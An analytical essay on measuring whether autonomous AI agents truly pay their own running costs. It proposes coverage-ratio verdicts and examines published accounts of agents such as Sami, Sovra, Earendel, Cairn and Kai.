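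An investigator can ask for contracts, look for automatic refill settings and check whether the creator rescued earlier agents, but can't prove that nobody has promised to fund the agent. The investigator can therefore report that an agent has had no top-up since month 8, for example, but usually can't conclude that it has no sponsor.

The second simulation by Dogariu and Pouwelse includes such a promise. A program paid the servers an income, suspended it when the population reached 60 to protect the computer running the simulation, and resumed it when the count fell to 40. The fleet survived several of these pauses in 510 days, but each pause ended before the fleet could die out. Servers with a more cautious setting had to hold larger reserves before making a copy, yet they died at a higher rate during the pauses, 0.0088 a day against 0.0066 for the less cautious ones. This was a single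 run, so chance may explain the difference.

Some designs would make a lapse easier to verify. With the cycle charge in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, an unbroken series of cycles on the blockchain would show that the agent stayed solvent throughout. But the money could come from anyone, so the investigator would still have to find out who funded the account.

### Withdrawals to the creator

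Money that the agent sends its creator isn't a running cost if the agent could have kept it and continued running. Such a payment doesn't change the coverage ratio, but it lowers the balance and shortens the time to exhaustion. If the creator of the example agent took $200 in month 12, the remaining $60 would last about 12 days on the corrected income figures. Yaron's index doesn't show how to treat these payments, because Schreiner and Yaron leave out dividends for simplicity.

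Some payments to the creator are running costs, such as $50 a month for necessary repairs or for a license the agent needs to keep operating. The profit-sharing arrangement that Qu and colleagues call a taxation model is different, because the agent pays only when its balance exceeds a set level.

Withdrawals should also be matched with top-ups. If a creator takes out $500 for safekeeping and returns it a month later, a list of deposits would show a $500 top-up even though the creator hasn't subsidized anything. The accounts should show total top-ups, total withdrawals and the net. In the example, the creator openly put in $1,630 over the year, so a $500 withdrawal would leave net support of $1,130.

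A large final payment to the creator may have nothing to do with profit. When an EternalSeedBox server is within two days of losing its lease, it sends its whole balance to the richest server it can find. If it finds none, it sends the money to the operator's wallet. A restart wipes the server's list of peers, so the operator can receive the money even when other servers are still running.

### A decision rule

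No published standard seems to set the ratio at which an AI agent counts as self-funding. The break-even condition from Qu and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it is a definition for forecasting and does not test who the customers are.

The nearest official test is the one statisticians use to classify state-controlled producers, such as public water companies, as either businesses or part of the government. The *GFSM 2014 update Proposed Recommendations Document* (2026), a draft revision of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual on government finance statistics, keeps the expectation that a public business's sales will average at least half of its production costs over several years. An older IMF paper describes a firmer European version, which required sales of more than 50% of costs over a range of years and ignored minor fluctuations.

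That threshold is too low for identifying self-funding agents. It is meant to test whether prices influence what a producer supplies and what customers buy, and a producer can pass while the state pays nearly half of its bills. An agent that covers 50% of its costs stops running when its sponsor stops paying the rest.

The IMF draft's procedure is more useful than its number. It doesn't subtract subsidies from costs, and it counts government payments as sales only if any producer doing the same work would receive them. The second rule could also distinguish a platform's rebate to every seller from a special deal for one agent. Statisticians reclassify a producer only when a change in its pricing has lasted several years or is expected to. Large guarantees also make a corporation more likely to count as part of government, because the prospect of rescue loosens its budget constraint. The draft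 classifies a new unit by what it intends to charge, but that rule doesn't carry over to agents because any creator can say its agent is intended to cover its costs.

The following rule uses two coverage ratios for an agent, both measured over six months. The *low ratio* counts only income with positive evidence of independence, and the *high ratio* also counts income that the search couldn't rule out as independent.

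| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Self-funding | The low ratio is at least 1, it stays at 0.8 or more without the largest customer, and the agent has outlasted a lapse in creator support of at least three months that its savings could not have covered |
| Provisionally self-funding | The low ratio is at least 1, but the agent fails another condition in the row above |
| Partly self-funding | Both ratios are at least 0.5 and below 1 |
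| Sponsor-funded | The high ratio is below 0.5 |
| Undetermined | Any other case |

Of the rule's numbers, only the 1 follows from arithmetic. The 0.5 follows the statisticians' convention, and the 0.8, the six months and the three months are judgments that others could reasonably set differently. The rule doesn't require the 95% interval to lie above 1, because that would exclude nearly every agent with fewer than a few hundred customers. The largest-customer condition and the lapse provide some of the protection that requirement would give. A sponsor-funded verdict should name the main sponsor, since an agent that depends on token sales isn't creator-subsidized. An agent should keep its old label until the new condition has held for three months in a row, so that labels don't switch back and forth.

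At the end of month 12, the example agent's high ratio is 0.96. If the investigator can confirm everyone except the $200 customer, the low ratio is 0.51. The agent is partly self-funding by either ratio, so the verdict doesn't depend on who that customer is. An investigator who used only the last three months would have moved the agent from self-funding to less than half self-funded.

### Agents that copy themselves

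When an agent copies itself, one wallet can look self-supporting while the family as a whole loses money. In EternalSeedBox, a server that can afford it rents a second server, installs its own software there, and sends the new wallet 40% of the Bitcoin it has left after paying the child's server bill. By default, the parent must also keep enough to cover 90 days of its own running costs. A dying server's last transfer can also make the recipient look very profitable that month. Like a Spore.fun parent's spending on a child, these payments bring no new money into the family.

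To correct for this, the investigator counts the parent agent and all its copies, including those no longer running, as one unit. The investigator then divides the unit's independent income by its running cost, including the cost of making new copies.

Suppose the question-answering agent earns $420 one month, costs $300 to run, and makes a copy. It spends $40 on fees and failed attempts, pays $80 for the copy's server, and sends it $100. The copy earns $30 from customers and spends $110 on model calls.

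| Accounts | Counted as income | Counted as cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, ignoring the copy | $420 | $300 | 1.40 |
| Copy, judged by its wallet | $130 | $110 | 1.18 |
| Family | $450 | $530 | 0.85 |

Both wallets look healthy, yet the family spent $80 more than it earned. The parent's ratio of 1.40 is still worth reporting because it suggests that the agent could cover its own expenses if it stopped copying itself. But it may not be able to stop. In the EternalSeedBox run with income, the median server lived 60 days, and there were 268 births in 510 days, about one every two days. For a family like that, copying is maintenance, because new servers have to replace the ones that die.

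The list of family members can come from the inheritance payments on the blockchain or from the software's own records. For instance, Conway Research's published Automaton code includes a component for creating children and tracking their lineage.

Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that a network of this kind can sustain itself as long as income exceeds rent. Their simulation tests the mechanism but leaves open whether customers would supply that income. A program paid the servers directly, at a rate set to ten times the rent because about half of the payments failed to arrive. By the definition used for real agents, the fleet had no independent income.

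### Agents that are no longer running

Most agents anyone can examine today are still running. Agents with neither customers nor a patient sponsor disappear, so studying only the survivors makes self-support look more common than it is. For example, someone who looked only at Spore.fun's surviving agent would miss its 13 descendants.

Suppose creators launch 100 agents in January, each costing $300 a month. Eighty of them cover 10% of their costs and shut down after four months, when their creators give up. The other 20 run all year and cover 90%.

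| Group | Independent income | Running cost | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 survivors | $64,800 | $72,000 | 0.90 |
| 80 agents that stopped | $9,600 | $96,000 | 0.10 |
| All 100 | $74,400 | $168,000 | 0.44 |

Someone who calculated the figure in December using only the agents still running would get 0.90, twice the figure for the whole group. To avoid this, a study should list every agent launched in a given period, follow each one until it stops, and keep the stopped agents in the totals. A registry helps with the list because a registration usually outlasts the agent, but agents that were never registered will still be missing.

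Snapshots exaggerate lifespans too. A server that lives for 500 days is ten times as likely to be alive on a randomly chosen day as one that lives for 50. When the EternalSeedBox run ended, 80 servers were alive and 190 had died, and most of the longest-lived servers were among the 80. Their full lifespans are unknown because the simulation ended while they were still running. A study of real agents will have the same problem with any agent still running when it closes, and should record "still running after 12 months" instead of a lifespan of 12 months.

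Survival doesn't prove that an agent covers its own costs, because a creator can keep an unprofitable agent alive for years. If half of the 20 survivors covered 170% of their costs and the other half 10%, their combined ratio would still be 0.90, although ten of them would depend almost entirely on a sponsor. The study should therefore report both the combined ratio and the number of agents under each verdict.

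## What the accounts of working agents show

Very few AI agents have public figures for both income and running costs, and nearly all of those figures come from the agents or the people who run them. It therefore matters in each case who reported the numbers, who paid the bills, who the customers were, and how much of this an outsider can check.

### OpenLife's six agents

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents that a Japanese research team started in spring 2026. The agents had no assigned task and were meant to keep themselves going. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left counted as dead, much like one of Conway's Automatons. Each agent started with $600. None earned enough to continue before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers gave the agents a "basic income" of $15 a day.

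The $600 and the allowance are both creator top-ups, but neither would appear on a blockchain because the budget consists of model credits, not a wallet balance. Sami, the first of the six, also had a wallet on the Base network. An early post by sami openlife, Sami's name on the programming site DEV Community, lists 0.0077 ether in that wallet, set aside for future use. Tracing that ether would not reveal who paid for the model.

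The first income that the researchers credit to an agent's own initiative was $5, from a stranger who in June bought *Living AI: 20 Essays*, a book Sami had compiled from its own writing. Masumori and colleagues state that the agents remain "externally subsidized". The subsidy also included labor, because people created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents asked for. Nobody has published how many hours this work took.

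The researchers blame the shortfall partly on the agents, which were much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, and partly on websites designed for humans, which ask for phone numbers and CAPTCHAs. Sami's account fits the second explanation. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on Sami's blog, describes five sources of income that failed within 40 days. Two publishing sites shut Sami's accounts, a third limited its posting, one job market rejected every bid, and another never produced a job.

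### What Sami cost to run

That post gives Sami's budget as $30 a day, or $2,370 over 79 days. Sami's income was $50, so the coverage ratio is about 2%.

The $2,370 cost figure is doubtful. In sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026), the original $600 covers thirty days at $20 a day. On day 58, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* reported a budget of $15 a day and total costs of $870. Reaching $2,370 three weeks later would have meant spending about $71 a day, far more than either post reports. Both totals were calculated by multiplying a daily budget by the number of days rather than taken from bills.

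The best evidence of actual spending comes from Sami's first week. sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026) reports that $499 of the $600 was left after seven days, so Sami was spending about $14.40 a day. At that rate, the money would have lasted about 42 days from the start on 27 March and run out around 7 May, two days before the researchers introduced the allowance. This agrees with the paper and suggests that the $30 figure is too high, at least for the first two months.

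| How the cost is calculated | Cost to day 79 | $50 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 a day throughout | $2,370 | 2.1% |
| $870 to day 58, then $30 a day | $1,500 | 3.3% |
| $600, then $15 a day from 9 May | $1,140 | 4.4% |

All three totals leave out the servers. When GitHub banned Sami's account in the first week, one collaborator set up a replacement code server and another supplied a rented machine. Including these servers would lower every percentage in the table.

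### Who paid the $50

Sami earned the $50 in its second week by building a program called Mention Guardian Bot for "an early client". Neither post names the client or the payment method, so a reader can't trace the money.

The $50 should be treated with caution because Masumori and colleagues describe the $5 book sale in June, about two months later, as the first income an agent earned outside any task the researchers had assigned. Either the $50 was payment for an assigned task, or the researchers didn't know about it or didn't count it.

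Sami also had a business connection with the project by then. sami openlife's *Day 6* says that "my human" offered Sami a position at Their Inc., a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents. Masumori lists the same company as an affiliation. If Their Inc. or a team member was the client, the $50 was a creator top-up. The timing is suggestive, but no public record connects the company to the payment. The search couldn't rule out the $50 as income, so Sami's coverage ratio to day 79 is anywhere from zero to about 4%.

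### The "self-employed" agent

In August 2026, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* introduced Sami to business readers. In its account, a research team gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own. Five ran out of money and shut down, while Sami survived by freelancing and selling books. The article concludes that agents do not have to depend on a company's API budget or a person's credit card.

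Enterprise DNA based the story on one thread on X and rightly warned readers to treat the details carefully. According to the paper's record, which runs to mid-June, the whole group spent its starting money and then kept running on the allowance. Some of the others may have stopped later, but Sami didn't keep running on its earnings after its $600 ran out, and the researchers never walked away.

samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* reports that Sami sold eleven books for $55 between June and 12 August. Masumori set up the storefront and payment processing because Sami couldn't. If the first sale was on 14 June, as samiopenlife's *170 Essays, 1 Sale* reports, the $55 came in over 60 days. (The paper gives day 85, which would be about 19 June.) At $15 a day, the model would have cost $900 over the same period, so sales covered at most 6% of that cost. Breaking even on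 the model alone would have taken sales of three books a day, and Sami was selling about one every five or six days.

Few people were buying the books. samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (2026) reports that one reader, described as a stranger, bought three of the first six sold. This is some evidence that $15 of the income came from someone independent of the creator. The later sales are harder to interpret. samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Numbers Jump* reports that the count rose overnight from six to ten, but then describes two purchases of three books each, which would be six new sales instead of four. It also says that both purchases may have come from one person. The storefront's sales records could settle this, but only the account holder can export them.

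### The Polish operator's agent

An appeal on Manifund, a site where people seek donations for projects, describes an agent with simpler finances. In August 2026 its operator in Poland gave the agent a server and 21.50 USDC and told it to pay for itself. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent appeared to have made $1.11.

The operator paid for the server and estimates, without having metered it, that it cost $10 a day. At that rate, the agent's balance of 22.61 USDC would have covered little more than two days, which confirms that the agent wasn't paying.

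The appeal describes the agent as roughly 125 times short of its costs. But a 30-day month at $10 a day costs $300, which is about 270 times $1.11, a coverage ratio of 0.4%. A factor of 125 would fit about 14 days at $10 a day, or a full month on a server costing less than $5 a day. The agent falls far short of its costs either way, but the factor for a full month at $10 a day is more than twice the published one.

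The agent's work seems to have been good. It made 50 submissions for *bounties*, which are rewards for completing a posted task. None were rejected, and two won first place, one against 128 people. All its earnings came from bounties rather than from selling a service. They count as independent income if the people who posted the bounties have no connection with the operator. The agent earned $1.11, or about two cents a submission, and used $6 of server time.

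Outsiders can check part of this. The operator describes the wallet as public and, after finding an error in a spreadsheet, reads the balance directly from the USDC contract. The list of transfers would show whether the $1.11 gain is net of any spending or top-ups. It would also show whether the prizes for the two winning entries were paid into this wallet, which is in doubt because $1.11 is surprisingly little for two first prizes. The server bill is the operator's estimate, and the appeal doesn't make clear whether the $10 includes model calls.

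### Counting what other agents sell

The same operator looked for buyers. On 21 August, a program scanned the whole x402 registry and found 15,155 listings with about $32,000 in sales over 30 days. One listing, which sells gift cards, made 68% of that. The others averaged about 68 cents each, and the median listing made two cents. Paying the invented agent's $300 monthly bill would take the sales of 15,000 median listings, nearly as many as the registry contains.

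The gift card figure probably overstates earnings too, because a gift card seller has to buy the card and keeps only the margin.

By 31 August the registry had 14,441 listings, almost 5% fewer than ten days earlier. Hundreds appeared and disappeared each day. Another marketplace, OpenTask, had 290 agents offering work and had never recorded a contract. The operator's twelve programs on Apify, a marketplace for web tools, had no users.

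The result is consistent with the study by Ling and colleagues, in which the median advertised seller on Base had earned $3.96 in its lifetime. The two medians aren't directly comparable, because one seller's address can have many listings. The census also counts sales regardless of who funded the buyers, so it gives an upper limit on genuine demand through that registry. The operator proposes to repeat the count every month for a year, which would show whether August was typical.

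### Sovra, a cartoonist that is said to pay its way

Sovra is the best-known agent whose makers present it as self-supporting. EigenCloud's *Sovra* (2026) announced it in February as an AI cartoonist running in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the host can't read. It auctions a custom cartoon for stablecoins every six hours. It has no token, so it lacks the most common source of investor money.

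At launch, Sovra's roadmap still listed paying for its own computing and model use as a future step. It also listed an auction of rights to Sovra's revenue, planned for when earnings exceed spending, which would bring in investor money. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era* later described Sovra as paying for its own compute, and its *From wallet to company* called Sovra an agent that "sustains itself financially". Neither announcement gives figures for Sovra's income or costs.

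The agent's income should be easy to check. According to the setup guide in mpjunior92's *Sovra*, a public copy of the agent's code, the auction contracts on Base and Solana hold each bid and send the winning one to the agent's treasury. Anyone could add up those transfers and trace the bidders' money. EigenCloud's own staff may have bid, and their payments would count as top-ups rather than income.

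Sovra's expenses aren't public. According to the guide, whoever deploys the agent must supply a key for Anthropic's models, optionally one for a voice service, and set up billing with the cloud host. These services would normally bill the deployer, although Sovra's treasury could reimburse the deployer. EigenCloud, the agent's creator, is also the cloud host, so it sets the price of computing and receives even genuine payments for it.

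Sovra's four auctions a day come to about 120 a month, so the average winning bid would have to be about $8.30 to cover each $1,000 of monthly costs. An agent that generates images and narrates its work in a synthetic voice could easily cost $1,000 a month, but Sovra's coverage ratio is unknown without the invoices.

### Two agents with substantial sales

An agent called Earendel, which sold collections of AI prompts, earned far more than Sami in far less time. *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on Indie Hackers by Earendel's creator, reports $880.30 from 26 sales in the week to 24 February 2026. The creator spent the money on a Mac Mini for the agent.

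Buying a computer doesn't show that the agent covered its running costs, which the post omits. The $880 would have covered the week unless the agent cost more than $125 a day to run, so its ratio of income to costs that week was probably above 1. But only about $25 had come in by the fifth day, and the rest arrived in the next two. We would need a longer record to tell whether the income came from a business or a burst of publicity.

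Much of the money also looks more like donations than sales. One product was free and the other had a minimum price of $12, so the 26 sales would have brought in at most $312 at minimum prices. Buyers chose to pay at least $568 more than that, and one paid $185. The creator thought people were "voting for the experiment". The buyers did receive something, and there is no sign that they knew the creator, but few businesses could count on customers paying several times the asking price. The creator also contributed labor by posting on Reddit, where one post got more than 200,000 views, and by approving the agent's tweets.

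Cairn is the closest thing to a documented counterexample. *Open source trust rails for the agent economy* (Cairn, 2026), an appeal written in the agent's name, reports about $181 of revenue in the first five days of a business that opened on 6 August. The business sells answers to questions, a manual and technical reports. By 15 August about $240 had come in. The business started with roughly $90, and the appeal doesn't identify who provided it.

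Cairn's accounts are unusually open. Its treasury address is public, and it records unsolicited transfers as tips instead of revenue. A human co-signer has to approve every outgoing payment. Some recent income comes by card through a supporter's merchant account, so the blockchain no longer records all of Cairn's income.

The appeal leaves out the price of Cairn's largest cost, its model subscription. It does request $3,000 for about six months of model use on free software and public records, which comes to $500 a month, or about $164 for the ten days. The $240 would more than cover that, but the request is for only part of Cairn's work. If the commercial part used the same amount, the bill would be about $330 and the ratio 0.73, before adding hosting or subtracting any tips from the $240. If Cairn pays for the subscription, the payments should appear in the treasury, and if they don't,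 somebody else is paying.

### Agents that report a subsidy

Two other agents disclose that their operators pay for the model. Kai (2026), in *Agent Economics*, lists monthly costs of about $85, of which $55 is for the model and $30 for a server. By 20 April, its 79th day, Kai had received about 19,950 sats (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) in tips and 9 sats in payments for services. At an illustrative price of $100,000 a bitcoin, the tips come to about $20 and the sales to less than a cent. Running Kai for 79 days would have cost about $220, so the coverage ratio is effectively zero, or about 9% if tips are included.

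Satoshi is an agent that runs a node on Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments. After 19 days, it reported that it was "nowhere near" breaking even. It charges 10 sats for each message it supplies and estimates that it needs 3,500 to 4,000 sales a month. Its calculation includes 350 sats a month for the 1.4 million sats tied up in the node. That is too low, because a 3% yearly return on that sum would be 3,500 sats a month. The operator pays for the model, which is the largest cost.

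### The cases side by side

In the table, the low end of each range for independent income counts only income with positive evidence of independence, and the high end also includes income that nobody has ruled out as independent. "None reported" means only that no published account mentions any.

| Agent and period | Creator money | Investor money | Independent income | Full running cost | Coverage ratio | Missing records |
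|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sami, 27 March to 13 June | About $1,140, plus servers and labor | None reported | $0 to $50 | At least $1,140; $2,370 by Sami's count | 0 to 4% | Model bills; name of the $50 client |
| Sami, 14 June to 12 August | About $900 if the allowance continued | None reported | $15 to $55 | At least $900 | 2 to 6% | Allowance after mid-June; buyers' names |
| OpenLife's other five, to mid-June | $600 each, then $15 a day | None reported | None reported | Not published | About 0% | Each agent's bills |
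| Polish operator's agent, one month | $21.50 plus about $300 for the server | None reported | $0 to $1.11 | About $300 | 0 to 0.4% | Metered bill; bounty payers |
| Kai, to 20 April | About $140 for the model | None reported | Up to 9 sats | About $220 | About 0% | Who paid for the server |
| Satoshi, 19 days | Model costs, amount unknown | None reported | Not published | Not published | Below 100% by its own account | Sales and model bills |
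| Earendel, one week | $50, plus any unpaid bills | None reported | $0 to $880 | Unknown | Unknown | Running costs; buyers' names |
| Cairn, ten days | Unknown | None reported | $0 to $240 | Unknown | Unknown | Subscription bill; split between sales and tips |
| Sovra, since February | Unknown | No token | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Auction totals; computing and model bills |

None of these agents has public accounts showing that independent income covered its full running cost for even one month. Under the coverage-ratio rule, Sami, Kai and the Polish operator's agent are sponsor-funded, although none of their records covers the required six months. Earendel, Cairn and Sovra are undetermined.

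In most cases the main missing record is the model bill.

### What so few cases can support

The measured cases show that an agent can have real customers, a wallet and a reputation for supporting itself while somebody else pays at least 94% of its bills, but they can't show how common this is. OpenLife, the Polish operator and Kai are three separate projects with ratios close to zero. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 63% of all agents supporting themselves, because the chance of picking three that don't would then be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.05.

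The published accounts also aren't a random sample. Researchers and hobbyists publish accounts because they are interested in the experiment itself, and they may not choose the most profitable work. Someone whose agent makes money has a reason to keep quiet, since competitors could copy it. Companies that sell services for agents have a reason to publicize success, with or without figures.

These accounts also leave out agents that failed. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* (2026) lists 66 agents that had stopped by May 2026 on a platform where users fund each agent with a deposit. One ran for 950 cycles without attracting a customer. Some ran out of money, but users shut others down early, including one that had just received its first request, so nobody can tell whether those agents would have covered their costs. The list gives no income figures.

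These agents' income may also depend on their novelty. Sami's first-week article about its own existence drew more than 200 views, while its news summaries drew three at most. Earendel's buyers were following a story about an AI trying to buy a computer. Money from curious strangers is independent income, but agents selling essays about being agents would probably find fewer readers once many others did the same.

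The Polish operator also acknowledges that one agent's failure doesn't show whether the market lacked buyers or the agent wasn't good enough. Running several different agents under the same accounting rules would help separate these explanations. OpenLife came closest, with models from three companies and one run locally, but all six agents shared the same software and team.
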